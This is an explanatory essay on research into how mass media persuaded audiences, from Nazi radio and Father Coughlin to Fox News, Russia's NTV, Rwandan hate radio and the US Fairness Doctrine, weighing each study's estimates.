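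The decrease in denunciations suggests that Nazi radio changed some listeners' minds about the regime. Broadcasts can also help people coordinate, by telling those who already hate a minority that the authorities will let them act on it. If Nazi radio had done only this, denunciations would have risen in cities with many antisemites, and risen slightly or stayed the same in cities with few. They would not have fallen anywhere, because learning that an act will go unpunished gives nobody a reason to avoid it. Adena and colleagues think that people who knew the claims about Jews were false concluded that the government was dangerous, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

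This does not rule out coordination in the hostile cities, where both explanations predict an increase. Deportations may also have fallen because Jewish listeners took the broadcasts as a warning and fled, although that would not explain the fall in letters as easily. The backfire also depends heavily on the medieval measure. In the quarter of places with the lowest nationalist vote in 1924, the economists generally found that radio had no effect rather than a negative one. It is safer to conclude that propaganda did much more where people were already inclined to believe it, and that it may have backfired where they were not.

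Personal networks may help to explain the pattern. Listeners whose neighbours had lived peacefully alongside Jews for generations had some way to check the slanders they heard on the radio, while those whose neighbours repeated the slanders heard them reinforced.

### Hitler's speeches

The belief that Hitler could talk people into anything helped to start modern research on persuasion. Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar who had observed Nazi propaganda, went to Ohio in 1940 to find out whether an American campaign could manipulate voters. His survey was among those that produced the theory of "minimal effects". *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) was the first study to test the effects of Hitler's own campaigning on a national scale.

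Hitler made 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Selb and Munzert compared changes in the Nazi vote in places within ten kilometres of an appearance with changes in places he had been just as likely to visit, judging by factors such as the size of the electorate, his earlier visits and the distance to an airfield. Most of the differences were within one percentage point of the electorate, and few were distinguishable from zero.

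The only clear gain from Hitler's appearances came in the presidential runoff of April 1932, and it was too small to change the result. Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and stayed out of it himself, while Hitler used an airplane to appear 21 times. In 1930, Hitler's appearances lowered nearby turnout by 2.4 percentage points, apparently at the Communists' expense. This fits evidence that Nazi violence frightened opponents away from the polls.

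The method measures only what a visit added to everything else the party was doing in the area. It would miss any nationwide effect of Hitler's reputation, and Selb and Munzert do not know who attended. But if his speeches were as powerful as they are reputed to be, some of their effect should have shown up in the places where he gave them.

This result does not contradict the findings on radio. People who went to a rally had chosen to hear Hitler, and many probably supported him already. Radio also reached people who had bought their sets for the music. Hitler's rivals could respond to a rally with a meeting the next evening, but from February 1933 they could not reply on the air. His speeches did help in the runoff, which was also his most one-sided campaign before he took power.

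### What schools did

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for effects that outlasted the regime. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans seven questions about Jews. They classified respondents as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to three of the questions, such as whether Jews were partly to blame for their own persecution. About 4% of all respondents met this definition, but roughly 10% of those born in the 1930s did, more than double the share among people born in the decades just before and after.

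The increase was largest where antisemitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912, the same pattern Adena and colleagues found for radio. But the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members in a town did not help explain the increase. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and the Hitler Youth, which the regime used everywhere to teach racial hatred, influenced children more than the media did.

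They reached that conclusion partly by elimination. Every German child went to school, so there was no group without Nazi teaching to compare with. People born in the 1930s also grew up with bombing, defeat and occupation, which may have shaped their views too. The finding about radio concerns only what children still believed in old age, not whether their parents denounced a neighbour in 1938. Still, the difference was present in surveys taken more than fifty years after Nazi broadcasts and textbooks had gone.

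### Who exaggerated the power of propaganda

Propaganda was Goebbels's job, so he had an obvious interest in the claim that it had won Germany. Adena and colleagues quote the historian Clemens Zimmermann, who argues that Goebbels's boasts misled later historians into treating the media mainly as "a system of persuasion". Selb and Munzert quote Ian Kershaw, who similarly observes that most studies have assumed from the start that Nazi propaganda succeeded. Tworek reads Goebbels's remark of August 1933 as two separate claims, that the airplane helped the Nazis take power by letting Hitler campaign across the country, and that the radio helped them keep it.

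Mass unemployment, resentment of the peace treaty and the scheming of conservative politicians around Hindenburg did far more than either to bring Hitler to office. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, while the party was almost entirely absent from the radio. Tworek also cites a study of a small town whose only newspaper was right-wing. In a referendum in the 1920s, most of the town voted against the paper's instructions.

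The republic's officials also believed that propaganda was all-powerful. In *Agencies of disruption*, a review of Tworek's book on German news, Stuttaford notes Tworek's suggestion that the officials may have overestimated how far news could move the public, and that their fear of its influence led them to build the controls that the Nazis then used. The officials were partly right, since keeping the Nazis off the air does seem to have reduced the party's vote. But they wrongly assumed that people like themselves would always decide who could broadcast.

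Adena and colleagues conclude that restrictions on extremist speech can protect a young democracy, and Tworek concludes that state control of content can destroy one. Both are right, but about different years. The rule that kept Hitler off the air worked while his opponents held office, but it depended on state control of radio, which passed to him in a single day. The United States left stations privately owned, which gave demagogues there access to the air but no means of silencing everyone else. The few companies that control the most popular chatbots now raise a similar question about central control.

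West Germany tried to prevent any one government from controlling broadcasting. Bredow helped rebuild broadcasting after the war, and regional public corporations ran the stations. When Chancellor Konrad Adenauer tried to set up a federal television company, the Constitutional Court stopped him in 1961, ruling that neither the state nor any single group in society may control broadcasting.

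## Radio in the United States, 1926 to 1945

Radio stations in the United States were privately owned and sold airtime. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Royal Oak, outside Detroit, used this system to build a national audience. He began in 1926 with religious lessons for children and turned to economics when the Depression came. CBS carried him from 1930, then dropped him a year later because he would not tone down his attacks on bankers. He then built his own network by buying time from individual stations. In a Gallup poll of April 1938, 27.5% of Americans said they had listened to him regularly before the 1936 election. Wang uses this figure to estimate an audience of more than 30 million.

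Coughlin at first supported President Franklin Roosevelt. Wang classified every mention of Roosevelt in the surviving transcripts and found that in 1933 about two thirds were favourable and none were hostile. In 1936 almost 80% were hostile and none were favourable. By then Coughlin was calling the president a liar controlled by communists and "international bankers", a phrase most listeners took to mean Jews. He also helped found the Union Party, which ran William Lemke against Roosevelt that year.

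### What the broadcasts did to Roosevelt's vote

Wang used terrain as a natural experiment, calculating the strength of Coughlin's signal in some 2,000 counties outside the South, then recalculating it as if there were no hills or mountains. If two counties in the same state would receive equally strong signals without hills or mountains, any difference in their actual signals comes from the terrain between them and the stations.

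Outside the South, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was 2.4 percentage points lower where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger. Signal strength did not predict how counties had voted between 1920 and 1932, and network stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect. Coughlin had also not chosen his stations to reach Roosevelt's critics, since 25 of the 33 had carried him in 1933, when he was praising the president. When the estimate includes the South, where Coughlin had no stations and there were few Catholics, it falls to 1.4 points, and chance could explain it.

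Most of the lost votes went to the Republican, Alf Landon, who gained about two points. Coughlin could turn people against Roosevelt, but few of them took his advice to vote for Lemke. Catholics were more loyal to Coughlin, and in the quarter of counties with the largest Catholic share, Roosevelt lost 3.4 points and the smaller parties gained 1.4.

None of this threatened Roosevelt's reelection in 1936, when he carried 46 of the 48 states. Wang calculates that if exposure had been one standard deviation higher everywhere, Roosevelt would have lost only one more state, New Hampshire.

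### Where the 28% comes from

To turn the lost votes into a persuasion rate, Wang needed to know how many more people listened where the signal was stronger. The Gallup poll suggested that one standard deviation added 12.1 percentage points to the share of regular listeners. Dividing 2.4 by 12.1 gives about 20 lost votes for every 100 extra listeners. Coughlin could take votes only from people who would otherwise have backed Roosevelt, and Wang puts these at 70.7% of voters:

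f = 2.4 / (12.1 × 0.707) = 28.1%

The calculation assumes that the broadcasts did not affect turnout, and Wang found no sign that they did. It also relies on people remembering, 18 months later, what they had listened to before the election. Gallup did not record respondents' counties, so the listening figure comes from comparing states, while the vote figure comes from comparing counties. The formula attributes every lost vote to a regular listener. If Coughlin also persuaded occasional listeners, or people who heard his arguments from a neighbour, the true rate among regular listeners was lower.

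The least plausible number is the 70.7% that Roosevelt would have won without Coughlin. He won 58.4% in these counties, so it implies that Coughlin cost him 12 points. But about 30% of people outside the South said they listened regularly, and a persuasion rate of 28% among them would have cost Roosevelt only about six points. Replacing 70.7% with about 64.5%, which fits the listening data, raises the persuasion rate only to roughly 31%. Sampling error matters more, because Wang's standard error of 8.9 points means that the data are compatible with a rate from about 11% to 46%.

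### Effects that outlasted the broadcasts

Coughlin left the air in the spring of 1940, but counties where his broadcasts had come in clearly in 1936 continued to give Roosevelt less support. A one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with a Roosevelt vote share about 3.0 points lower in 1940 and 3.4 points lower in 1944. The gap shrank after Roosevelt died in 1945 and had disappeared by 1972.

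Oddly, the effect grew after the broadcasts ended. Coughlin's later talks, which opposed American entry into the war, may have added to it. Voters in places with a strong signal may also have disliked Roosevelt's foreign policy for reasons unrelated to Coughlin, and this would not show up in votes from before 1936. The later effect is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than Roosevelt's loss of votes in 1936.

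Coughlin's later broadcasts were openly antisemitic. Cities with a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1939 were about nine percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, the main pro-Nazi organisation in the country. Signal strength did not predict branches of an earlier pro-Nazi group in 1934, which makes it less likely that his signal was just stronger in places that already had Nazi sympathisers. Counties with a stronger signal also bought 17% fewer war bonds per person in 1944.

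Some listeners joined the Christian Front, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Charles E. Coughlin* describes as a militia-like group that Coughlin helped to inspire in 1938. Its members harassed Jews, many of them elderly people, women and children, on the streets of New York.

Coughlin's audience may also have heard less from his opponents. In a Gallup poll of April 1939, people in states where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger were 30 percentage points less likely to listen to news broadcasts regularly, and 15 points less likely to read a daily paper regularly. These numbers are rough because they compare only a few dozen states. If they are even partly right, they suggest that shared exposure had a limit, since a reply in the next day's paper would not reach listeners who had stopped reading it.

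### Licences without censorship

The Radio Act of 1927 set up a federal commission to assign wavelengths, and the Communications Act of 1934 replaced it with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Neither body could censor programmes, but every station needed a licence, and the commission renewed it only if the station served the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". In 1931 the first commission refused to renew the licence of the station run by Bob Shuler, a Los Angeles minister known for his aggressive on-air attacks.

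After that, a letter from the commission was often enough to influence what a station broadcast. Noell (2020) gives an example in *Broadcasting Faith*. In 1933, 169 stations carried a talk in which Joseph Rutherford, the leader of the Jehovah's Witnesses, predicted the destruction of the Catholic Church. The commission wrote to ask the stations whether they had broadcast it. One manager took the letter as a sign of disapproval and refused to renew Rutherford's contract at one of his stations. The commission held no hearings and insisted that it was only collecting facts.

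When a woman complained about Coughlin the previous winter, Commissioner Harold Lafount replied that he had no authority over a speaker. He added that if she and other listeners protested against the station that carried Coughlin, the commission would doubtless hold a hearing on its licence. Because the law gave the commission power over station licences, officials could put pressure on station owners without issuing an order.

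### How Coughlin lost the airwaves

On 19 November 1938, ten days after the Kristallnacht pogrom in Germany, FCC chairman Frank McNinch said in a speech on CBS that the commission would "employ every resource it has" against anyone who used radio for racial or religious persecution. The next day Coughlin condemned religious persecution on the air, but he repeated without criticism the Nazi claim that Jews were to blame for communism and Germany's troubles.

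The New York station WMCA then demanded to see Coughlin's scripts in advance. He did not send one, so on 27 November the station kept him off the air. Its president, Donald Flamm, said that the terms of its licence left it no choice, and he had paid particular attention to McNinch's speech. Thousands of Coughlin's supporters picketed the station. Most of his other stations continued to broadcast him.

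An industry rule did far more damage. In July 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters (1939) adopted a code that barred member stations from selling time for controversial issues, except in election campaigns. Stations were to provide the time free, and fairly to each side. The main reason given was that the people with the most money would otherwise control the debate. A separate clause banned attacks on anyone's race or religion. The rule also suited the stations commercially. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Broadcasting of Controversial Issues* points out that it kept them from offending audiences and advertisers.

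The government had encouraged the code. McNinch had discussed programme standards with the association's president the previous November. The White House press secretary spoke at the convention that adopted the code, and criticised commentators whose words delighted certain foreign powers. Everyone could tell whom he meant. Noell found that Roosevelt himself had drafted the passage.

The code took effect on 1 October. Coughlin was then buying time on more than 40 stations for about $6,600 a week, according to *Ban on Coughlin Under Code Indicated* in the trade magazine Broadcasting. His agent offered the stations a new series on American neutrality that would not attack any race or creed. The code committee ruled that paid talks on neutrality were controversial too. Some stations dropped him at once, while others honoured their contracts or meant to defy the ruling. Broadcasting's *First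 Code Act Brings NAB Discord* (1939) reported that a lawyer for one owner warned that open defiance could lead rivals to apply for a station's frequency. Later that month McNinch's successor at the FCC, James Fly, praised the code on CBS.

By the autumn of 1940 nearly every large station had refused Coughlin a new contract, and he gave up radio. The government banned his magazine, *Social Justice*, from the mail for repeating enemy propaganda. The Church acted last, in May 1942, when Archbishop Edward Mooney of Detroit ordered him to stop all activity outside his parish or lose his priesthood.

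### Resilience or censorship

The American Civil Liberties Union took both sides of this question within a year. Early in 1939 it complained that McNinch's speech was making stations afraid to broadcast Coughlin and others, contrary to the law against censorship. In October it defended the code. John Patt, a Cleveland station manager, had called the code "the first shackle on freedom of speech on the radio". Broadcasting (1939) reported the union's answer that the code had only taken the profit out of free speech and had put people with and without money on an equal footing. Patt was also an executive of Coughlin's home station in Detroit, which had refused to let a Unitarian minister, Walton Cole, reply to Coughlin.

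The union's second answer supports calling this resilience. Dozens of owners made the decision separately, and several held out for months. The rule applied to everyone, including the union, and Coughlin could still buy time for purely religious talks. The rule also led at least 15 of his stations to agree to broadcast a reply to his talk of 15 October 1939. After the war, the FCC adopted a similar duty of balance as the Fairness Doctrine.

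One argument for calling it censorship is that the committee turned Coughlin down for discussing neutrality, the issue on which he was attacking the president's policy, even though he had offered to leave out race and religion. Another is that the government put pressure on the industry. The president had helped write a speech urging it on, and the officials who praised the code also renewed the licences. When congressmen complained, the FCC replied that the code was voluntary and that the commission had played no part in drafting or enforcing it, which was true of the code's text but misleading about the official pressure behind it.

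Others soon came under the same pressure. In 1942 the FCC investigated a Los Angeles station that sold time to Shuler and to Ed Robbin, whom critics accused of being a Communist. The station's lawyer advised it to drop both. One of the FCC's own reports on the case found that Shuler's talks mostly did not follow the Nazi line.

On this evidence, Coughlin's removal was censorship, though much weaker than what a German minister could impose. Station owners had real choices, but they made them knowing what the officials who renewed their licences wanted. The removal gave Jewish Americans some protection, but it came late, more than a year after the Kristallnacht broadcast, and Wang's results for 1944 suggest that it did not undo the effects of Coughlin's earlier broadcasts.

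### Teaching people to spot propaganda

Other Americans tried to change the audience instead. In 1937 Clyde Miller, an education professor at Columbia who had written patriotic columns during the First World War, co-founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in New York. Its best-known product was a list of seven devices:

- Name-calling gives an idea or person a bad label.
- Glittering generalities attach a fine word, such as "freedom", to a proposal.
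- Transfer borrows the prestige of something respected, such as a church or a flag.
- Testimonial uses the approval of an admired person.
- Plain folks presents the speaker as one of the people.
- Card stacking selects facts, or invents them, to favour one side.
- Bandwagon tells listeners that everyone else already agrees.

In *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939), the sociologists Alfred McClung Lee and Elizabeth Briant Lee applied the list to Coughlin's speeches and printed a small symbol beside each device. The Institute sent bulletins and study guides to schools. By a common estimate, about a million pupils were using its methods by the end of the decade.

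The list is easy to learn because using it doesn't require judging whether a statement is true. Roosevelt used "plain folks" and "glittering generalities" in his fireside chats as freely as Coughlin did, and an honest appeal for war refugees might use all seven devices. Critics such as the political scientist Bruce Lannes Smith argued that students who learned to see tricks everywhere would become cynical about everything, including democracy. There was also little evidence that the lessons worked. When the educator Wilbur Osborn tested such teaching on high-school students in 1939, it did not make them noticeably harder to persuade.

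The charge that the Institute made its pupils cynical is plausible but unproven. Many Americans wrongly dismissed reports of the Holocaust a few years later, but no one has shown that the Institute's pupils were more likely to do so. The Institute suspended its work in January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It was short of money, and its directors feared that analyzing all propaganda impartially, including their own government's, would hamper the war effort.

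### The panic that mostly did not happen

The story that Orson Welles's *The War of the Worlds* caused mass hysteria is largely false, though it is the most famous evidence that radio listeners would believe anything. CBS broadcast the play, which opens with fake news bulletins about a Martian landing in New Jersey, on 30 October 1938, and newspapers reported the hysteria the next day.

The psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story scientific backing in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). Cantril estimated that six million people heard the play, that 28% of them took it for news, and that about 70% of those were frightened or disturbed, or roughly 1.2 million people. But the percentages came from a poll taken six weeks after the broadcast, when reports of the panic had spread widely. The vivid stories in the book came from interviews with 135 people, most of whom Cantril's team chose because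 the play had upset them.

The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow re-examined the evidence in a 2013 *Slate* article. A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households on the evening of the broadcast. Only 2% were listening to Welles, because most of the audience preferred a popular comedy show on NBC. None of the households said they were listening to news. Pooley and Socolow also object that Cantril treated fright as panic. They blame the legend on newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio and whose editors were glad to show that radio could not be trusted with news.

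Two per cent of 5,000 is about 100 households, so the survey is too small to rule out that a few listeners in every hundred were fooled. Some certainly were. The historian A. Brad Schwartz read about 2,000 letters that people wrote after the broadcast and found terror in some of them, but few accounts of people running away. Cantril's interviews also show something the legend leaves out, that many unsure listeners turned to another station or looked up the programme in the newspaper and found out that it was a play.

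The legend was useful to people who wanted more control over radio. Noell lists the play among the controversial programmes that preceded McNinch's meetings with the networks in November 1938. McNinch also warned broadcasters about religious hatred that month.

### Erie County, 1940

*The People's Choice* (1944), by Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, gave almost the opposite picture of the audience. For this survey of Erie County, Ohio, interviewers visited every fourth house to select about 3,000 people, then formed four matched groups of 600 from them. They interviewed one group, the panel, every month from May to November 1940. They interviewed each of the other groups only once more, to check whether repeated interviews were changing people's answers.

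Between May and October only 8% of the panel moved from one party to the other. Just over half kept their initial preference, and the campaign mainly gave them reasons to stay loyal. People tended to read and hear the side they already favoured.

When the researchers asked those who did change or make up their minds what had influenced them, many mentioned other people. On an average day, more of the panel talked about the election than heard a speech or read about it. The study classed about a fifth as opinion leaders, who had recently tried to convince someone about politics or had given advice. They followed the campaign more closely than the rest. The researchers suggested that ideas often pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, and from them to everyone else, which they called the two-step flow of communication. This was more a hypothesis than a finding, because the interviewers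 asked people whether they gave advice but did not trace a particular idea from one person to the next.

Wang estimates that Coughlin persuaded 28% of the regular listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. If 30% of people listened and about two thirds of them were Roosevelt voters, Coughlin changed about six votes in every hundred. That is slightly less than the 8% who changed parties in Erie County, so the two findings are largely consistent.

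The two studies also measured different kinds of persuasion. In a presidential campaign both parties broadcast and their successes partly cancel out, whereas Coughlin spoke every Sunday for years, often to people who heard little from the other side. Erie County is about 60 miles from both Detroit and Cleveland, where stations had carried him. He went off the air just as the interviews began, so the six-month panel could not detect any change he had produced over the previous six years. Any voters he had won over were already counted among Roosevelt's settled opponents in May.

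Lazarsfeld's idea may explain part of Wang's result. Wang compared whole counties, so the lost votes include those of people who never tuned in but heard Coughlin's case from a relative or fellow parishioner. That could be one reason Coughlin did best in Catholic counties, where a listener was more likely to have neighbours who trusted a priest.

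## Television, cable news and social media, 1945 to 2022

Lazarsfeld's successors turned the findings from Erie County into a general theory. In *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), Joseph Klapper argued that the media mostly reinforce what people already think. Klapper, who soon became head of social research at CBS, held that people pick programmes they expect to agree with, remember the parts that suit them, and discuss the content with friends who share their views. He allowed for exceptions, especially for new issues on which people had no opinion yet. But for a generation, political scientists treated small effects as the normal result.

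Surveys could not show whether Klapper was right, because they could not separate a programme's effect on its viewers from their reasons for watching it. Gregory Martin, a political scientist, told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the share of Republicans in Fox News's audience is about double that in CNN's, largely because conservatives choose a conservative channel. To measure persuasion, researchers needed to study people who had received a channel, or watched more of it, by chance.

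About 9% of American households had a television in 1950 and nearly 90% in 1960, but the FCC stopped issuing new station licences between 1948 and 1952, so some cities got television years before others. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, found that television lowered turnout and accounts for between a quarter and a half of the decline since the 1950s. People who bought a set gave up newspapers and radio, which covered politics more fully, and came to know less about politics. The effect was largest in midterm elections for Congress, which television hardly covered. Nobody on television had urged people not to vote, so a study that measured only persuasion would have missed the effect.

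### Fox News and the 2000 election

Rupert Murdoch launched the Fox News Channel in October 1996, and by 2000 it was to the right of every other large television news source. Whether a town received it depended heavily on which company owned the local cable system and when that company made a deal with Murdoch. By November 2000, one big operator offered the channel in 32.5% of its towns, while another, which had signed late, offered it in 7.5%. DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences to compare 9,256 towns in 28 states in *The Fox News Effect* (2007).

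Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. These towns had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide. George W. Bush won the election by carrying Florida by 537 votes. Republican Senate candidates also gained, although the channel gave most of them little coverage, so it seems to have shifted viewers' general political outlook as well as their opinion of Bush.

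The persuasion rate is much less certain than the votes, because it depends on who counts as a viewer. The economists used a household survey that measured audiences in two ways. The stricter measure came from week-long diaries and counted people who had watched for at least half an hour at a stretch. By this measure, having Fox News on the local cable system raised its audience by 3.7 percentage points when the economists compared towns in the same congressional district. The looser measure counted anyone who said they had watched at all in the past seven days. The economists could not estimate the rise in this audience directly, so they multiplied the diary figure by about 3.4, the ratio between CNN's audiences on the two measures, and got 12.7 points. Fox News's own ratio was higher, and using it would have made the persuasion rate lower. The gain in votes in this comparison was 0.42 points,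 so the two rates are

f = 1.024 × 0.42 / 12.7 = 3.4%

f = 1.024 × 0.42 / 3.7 = 11.6%

where 1.024 adjusts for people who do not vote and people who would have voted Republican anyway. Comparing towns in the same county raises the effect on votes and lowers the effect on the audience, and the rates become 8.3% and 28.3%. A range of 3 to 28% therefore describes one channel in one election. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, the two economists give 4 to 8% as their baseline.

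Viewers did not seem to learn to discount Fox News. If they had been unsure of its slant at first and then recognized it, its influence should have faded, but DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the effect was no smaller in 2004. The effect was smaller in towns where viewers had more cable channels to choose from.

An earlier draft of DellaVigna and Kaplan's paper reported no effect. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later obtained better records and found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News on cable actually had it. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but correcting them lowered the estimate to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Fox News still seems likely to have affected votes, but probably by less than half a point.

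### Channel numbers

By 2002 almost every cable subscriber could get Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare places with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used its position in the channel line-up. People flick through the low numbers more often, so they watch a channel more when it is number 25 than when it is number 65. Cable companies had mostly given each new channel whatever number was free, then left it there to avoid confusing customers.

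Lowering Fox News's channel number by one standard deviation led people to watch it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Among those it drew in, this raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.3 percentage points. The estimate for MSNBC was close to zero but imprecise. Fox News's cable position did not predict how much satellite subscribers in the same area watched it. Those subscribers shared their neighbours' politics but had a different channel line-up, so this is evidence that the results do not simply reflect cable companies giving Fox News better slots in conservative places.

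Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose channels that suit their views and those channels gradually shift their views further. They used it to simulate elections without Fox News. The Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 lower in 2004 and 6.34 lower in 2008. The effect increased as the channel's audience grew and the channel moved to the right. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were larger than he and Martin had expected.

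The effect may well have grown, but the 2008 figure, which implies a fourteenfold increase, deserves some suspicion. John McCain won about 46% of the two-party vote that year. Subtracting 6.34 points leaves 40%, slightly less than Herbert Hoover received in 1932, during the Depression. The estimate also assumes that no other conservative outlet would have picked up the viewers.

### An independent channel in Russia

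In 1999 the Russian state controlled every national television channel except NTV, which reached about three quarters of the population. NTV had taken over the frequencies of a Soviet educational channel, so its reach depended largely on where Soviet engineers had put transmitters. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared how places with and without the signal voted in that December's parliamentary election. Allowing for differences in population and income, the two groups of places had voted alike before NTV first covered a campaign seriously.

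Where people could watch NTV, the main pro-government party, Unity, received 8.9 percentage points less of the vote, the large opposition parties received 6.3 points more, and turnout was 3.8 points lower. The persuasion rate was about 8% for NTV's messages in favour of the opposition and about 65% for its messages against Unity. As with German radio, it was easier to dissuade people from voting for one party than to persuade them to vote for another.

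These effects are many times larger than those of Fox News in 2000. Russian parties were new and few voters had lasting loyalties, which is one of Klapper's exceptions. NTV was also the only national channel that criticised the government, though its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, had backed the opposition, so it was not neutral. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, and viewers lost the alternative whose effects the study had measured.

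### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. Hutu hardliners had founded a private station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the year before. It quickly became the most popular in the country by mixing music and phone-in shows with talk of Tutsi plots. After unknown attackers shot down the Hutu president's plane on 6 April, RTLM's presenters urged the extermination of the Tutsi, whom they called cockroaches, and sometimes told listeners where to find particular people. Few villagers could read a newspaper, so radio was most villagers' only source of news.

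Rwanda's hills block radio signals, so some villages could receive RTLM and others could not. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used this as a natural experiment, calculating which villages had reception and counting the people in each whom local courts later prosecuted for violence. Where RTLM's coverage was one standard deviation greater, 12 to 13% more people took part in the violence. Coverage by the state station, Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, made no difference. By this estimate, RTLM accounts for about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total.

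The effect also spread beyond the listeners. Militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbours had good reception, and this indirect effect accounts for 16,000 militia members, compared with 6,000 for reception in the village itself. Violence by individuals outside the militias did not follow this pattern. Yanagizawa-Drott's explanation, which resembles Lazarsfeld's two-step flow, is that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then went to nearby villages and recruited men in person.

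In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a shortened version of a 2007 article, the political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the popular image of a "radio machete". He pointed out that violence began early in some regions that RTLM probably did not reach. Most of the killing took place in April, whereas the most violent of the surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. But only four of the 34 transcripts come from April, so the evidence on content is thin.

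Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. About 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men approached them in person. Straus concluded that radio had a "marginal but real impact", mainly by strengthening hardliners and signalling who was in charge. The book chapter version of the work, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), reached the same conclusion.

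The two accounts are closer than they look. If RTLM caused 10% of participation, the other 90% would have happened without it, which fits Straus's argument against writers who made radio the main cause. A man whom a militia leader fetched from his house would honestly tell an interviewer that radio had nothing to do with it, even if the leader had acted on what he heard on RTLM. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), on the political science blog Good Authority, noted early on that an average effect could not disprove Straus's central claim that broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence.

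A more damaging objection is that nobody knows who was listening. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, observes that the studies of Germany and Russia could check reception against real audiences, while the Rwandan study could not. In the median village, only a tenth of the area had a signal. Danning also found that adding reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of violence in villages not used to fit it. That test is not decisive, because a real cause that varies little from place to place can add almost nothing to a forecast. But it casts doubt on the figure of 51,000, which should be treated as a rough estimate.

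Other governments could have tried to silence the station, but in May 1994 US Defense Department officials advised against jamming RTLM, saying it would be ineffective and would cost about $8,500 per flight hour. The broadcasts continued until Tutsi-led rebels won the war in July. In 2003, nine years after the genocide, an international court convicted two of the men behind RTLM of inciting it.

### The Fairness Doctrine

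The American rule about balance grew out of the licensing system that had helped to remove Coughlin. In 1949 the FCC required every licensed broadcaster to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and to give opposing views a chance to be heard (Congressional Research Service, *Fairness Doctrine*, 2011). Stations had to work out who could best put the other case, without waiting for opponents to complain, and provide the time free if no sponsor would pay. A later rule gave a station that aired a personal attack one week to send the person attacked a tape or script and offer time for a reply.

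The Supreme Court upheld these rules in 1969. The case began when a Pennsylvania station broadcast a talk in which the preacher Billy James Hargis accused the writer Fred Cook of having worked for a communist-affiliated publication. The station then refused to give Cook airtime to reply. The judges reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government could require stations to share theirs. They said they would reconsider if the rules turned out to reduce discussion.

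Evidence soon accumulated that the Fairness Doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. Most complaints accused stations of covering an issue unfairly, and very few accused them of ignoring it, so the safest course was to avoid controversy. One station in southern California dropped a series on religious cults that it had started to prepare. Politicians also used the doctrine against their critics. *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998) cites a 1975 book by Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, which revealed that Democrats had organised complaints against hostile stations in the 1960s. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes abuse by both parties.

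The FCC concluded in a 1985 report that the fairness doctrine suppressed speech. In June 1987, President Reagan vetoed a bill to write the doctrine into law, and that August the FCC stopped enforcing it. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC Scraps 38-Yr. Fairness Doctrine for Broadcasters* reports that the FCC did so in a case about a television station in Syracuse, New York. Later attempts to revive the doctrine failed.

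Many people blame the repeal of the fairness doctrine for the partisan media that followed. This is plausible for talk radio. Rush Limbaugh's conservative show went national in 1988, and a station that carried three hours of it a day would have struggled to meet the old balance requirement. Hazlett and Sosa, who oppose content rules, argue that news and talk programmes multiplied after deregulation because the doctrine had been holding them back. Their comparison of radio before and after the repeal cannot separate its effect from that of other changes in those years. Music was moving from AM to FM, which left AM stations needing other programming, and satellites had made national shows cheap to distribute. An increase in talk programmes also doesn't mean that talk radio became more balanced.

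The repeal of the fairness doctrine had little to do with Fox News, because the doctrine was based on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and a cable channel does not use one. The Congressional Research Service concludes that applying the doctrine to cable or satellite companies would probably have violated the Constitution. The same reasoning would have protected websites. Americans' trust in government had also been falling since the mid-1960s, while the doctrine was still in force. Under the doctrine, an audience that heard an attack was also supposed to hear the reply, but this created shared exposure only while most people depended on a few stations.

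### Mobile internet and trust in government

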